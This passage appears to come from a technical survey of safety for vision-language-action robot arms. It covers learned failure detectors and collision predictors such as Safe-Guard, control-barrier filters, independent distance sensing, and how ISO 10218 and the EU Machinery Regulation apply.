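where $\mu_t$ describes the usual score of successful runs at that time. The margin $q_\alpha$ comes from conformal prediction, a method that sets thresholds from past examples. With $\alpha = 0.1$, about one successful run in ten should cause a false alarm. *FailureSpot* (2026) uses the same kind of threshold, but trains its detector on labels for individual moments instead of whole runs.

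The false-alarm rate holds only if new runs resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and degraded vision breaks that condition. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) therefore added runs with distracting objects, other visual changes and reworded instructions to SAFE's training and calibration data. This improved detection for all four combinations of policy and setting they tested, two in simulation and two on a real robot.

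For π0 on the real robot, the improved detector raised the F1 score, which balances missed failures against false alarms, from 0.41 to 0.54. But always predicting failure would have scored 0.73, because so many runs failed. For π0-FAST, the improved detector scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for always predicting failure.

*VLA-FAIL* (2026) detects failures without needing examples of them. It checks whether the policy's features are unusual compared with its training data, and whether successive action chunks agree where they overlap. A frozen image might pass both checks, because it can look normal and lead to consistent plans.

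Detecting a failure is also easier than identifying its type. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a detector correctly identified the type of failure in 17% to 30% of cases on unfamiliar simulated tasks, compared with 14% for guessing. On unfamiliar real-robot tasks, it was correct in 13% to 22% of cases, no better than guessing. An automatic response chosen by failure type would therefore often be wrong.

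### Predicting a collision before moving

Shan, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *WAtcher*, check each action chunk before the robot executes it. Their world-action model generates a rough image of what the chunk would lead to. A small network called Safe-Guard then uses that image, the current views, the robot's state and the planned commands to estimate the risk. Its score for the chunk is

$$\rho_t = \max\big(\max_k r_{t,k},\ r_t^{\text{cls}}\big)$$

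where $r_{t,k}$ is the risk of command $k$ and $r_t^{\text{cls}}$ is the risk of the chunk as a whole. A single dangerous command is therefore enough to reject the chunk. The arm then retreats by a limited amount and plans again from a new image. In simulation, three rejections in a row trigger a stop. The check takes 32 milliseconds.

Safe-Guard was trained on about 25,000 short movement segments, labelled by what physically happened, such as a collision or a dropped object. In 400 simulated trials on familiar tasks with new scenes, it cut the share of trials with a hazard from 27.0% to 10.8%. On four unfamiliar tasks, the share fell from 29.8% to 17.3%. Task success did not fall in simulation.

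Shan and colleagues set up three dangerous situations with a real UR7e arm. Hazards fell from 43 to 6 in 60 runs, and another 60 runs without obstacles produced 3 false alarms. In simulation, Safe-Guard wrongly rejected about 5% of safe chunks. If those errors were independent, a task with 20 chunks would have a 66% chance of at least one wrong rejection. That rate is tolerable when the robot responds with a short retreat, but not when each alarm shuts it down.

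Safe-Guard depends on the same cameras as the policy. Shan and colleagues created their hazards by altering movements, not images, so the results don't show whether Safe-Guard works when the view is degraded. If the image is frozen, the predicted outcome may show an empty space where someone has since put a glass.

### Protection without the policy's cameras

Limits on speed and force work regardless of what the cameras show. For example, halving the hand's speed cuts the average force of an impact to a quarter if the hand stops over the same distance. The robot can also use torque sensors or motor currents to detect unexpected contact and stop, but only after the arm has touched something.

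Distance sensors can act earlier. A laser scanner can detect an approaching person and slow or stop the arm. If the person walks at 1.6 m/s, the hand moves towards them at 0.5 m/s, and the system needs 0.1 s to react and 0.3 s to brake, the person covers 64 cm and the hand about 13 cm before the arm stops. The scanner therefore has to trigger the stop while the two are still at least 77 cm apart, plus a margin for measurement error. A safety-rated sensor also monitors itself and stops the machine if the sensor develops a fault, which an ordinary webcam doesn't do.

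A control-barrier filter corrects dangerous commands instead of stopping the arm. Let $h$ be the distance to an obstacle minus the smallest permitted distance. The filter chooses the command closest to the policy's command $u_\pi$ that keeps $h$ from shrinking too quickly:

$$u^{*} = \arg\min_u \lVert u-u_\pi\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(x)$$

With a minimum distance of 5 cm and $\gamma = 2$ per second, a hand 15 cm from a hot pan may approach it at up to 20 cm/s. At 7 cm the limit is 4 cm/s, and at 5 cm the hand may not move any closer. *ActFovea* cites VLSA, a 2025 system that places this kind of filter after a VLA policy.

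The filter's guarantee depends on how accurately it locates the obstacles. If a cup is 9 cm nearer than the filter calculates, the filter still allows the hand to move at 8 cm/s when it reaches the cup. A filter that takes the cup's position from the policy's own camera can therefore fail at the same time as the policy.

An arm can avoid hitting itself using only its joint readings, and it can avoid the table and walls using a measured plan of the workspace. Avoiding people and loose objects requires live sensing, preferably from a sensor that works in poor light and doesn't rely on the policy's cameras or network connection. In Shan and colleagues' real-robot test, a collision check based on depth measurements left 19 hazards in 60 runs, compared with 6 for Safe-Guard.

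Collision checks also miss dangers that don't involve hitting an obstacle. In simulation, Shan and colleagues gave a geometric check the exact positions of everything. The check cut trials with unwanted contact from 52 to 11 out of 400, but it cut trials with dropped or unsupported objects only from 56 to 49. Safe-Guard cut the trials with dropped or unsupported objects to 25.

### Industrial robot standards

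ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has had a new edition since February 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 its use in a workplace. As IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains, Part 2 assigns each safety function a default level of reliability:

| Function | Requirement | Default level |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | End all hazardous machine functions | PL c |
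| Protective stop | End the hazardous functions that a protective device controls | PL d |
| Reduced speed | Stay within a set limit of at most 250 mm/s | PL d |

Level d is stricter than level c and allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Safe-Guard let through 18% of hazardous chunks in simulation, so a learned monitor of this kind can supplement such functions but can't replace them.

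The new edition also includes rules for robots that share a space with people. The rules cover monitoring speed and distance and limiting force and pressure, and they distinguish clamping a body part from pushing it away. A new "normal stop" function has to bring the machine to rest safely, for example without accidentally releasing its load.

iTeh Standards' *Robotics* (2025) reproduces the scope of Part 1, which excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public. Part 1 therefore does not cover a VLA-controlled arm in a home kitchen.

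### What European law requires

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will replace the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to The Art of Service's *EU Machinery Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2023/1230)*. Several of its requirements bear directly on failing vision:

- A hardware fault or an error in the control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- The same applies to an interrupted power supply or communication network connection, which could include a stalled video link.
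- The machine must not drop or eject anything it is holding.
- An emergency stop has to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and must trigger protective movements where necessary.

The Regulation sets extra rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. These machines must stay within a defined task and movement space, people must be able to correct them at any time, and their safety software must keep records of its safety-related decisions for a year. A policy whose weights are fixed after training may not count as self-evolving. Test-time adaptation such as SALT fits the description better, and the Regulation forbids machines from changing their own settings or rules where this could create a hazard.

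According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, an outside body must also assess machine-learning components that have self-evolving behaviour and perform safety functions. This rule could cover a learned monitor that a manufacturer relies on for safety.

In 2026 the European Union adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, under which most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements will not apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

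Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers' protection uncertain. They describe a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person and leaves no record of why. However, the Omnibus also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for products to the same date, so moving machinery out of the Act doesn't by itself cause the delay. The Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements will apply in the meantime.

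### Robots that fall when they stop

A fixed arm can usually hold its position with brakes, but a two-legged robot that loses power can fall on someone. BSI, the British standards body, notes that existing standards for industrial robots and driverless trucks don't address the hazards of machines that balance actively.

ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap. It is still a committee draft, so its requirements can change. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which suggests completion around mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and ISO plans a separate second part on integrating these robots into particular applications.
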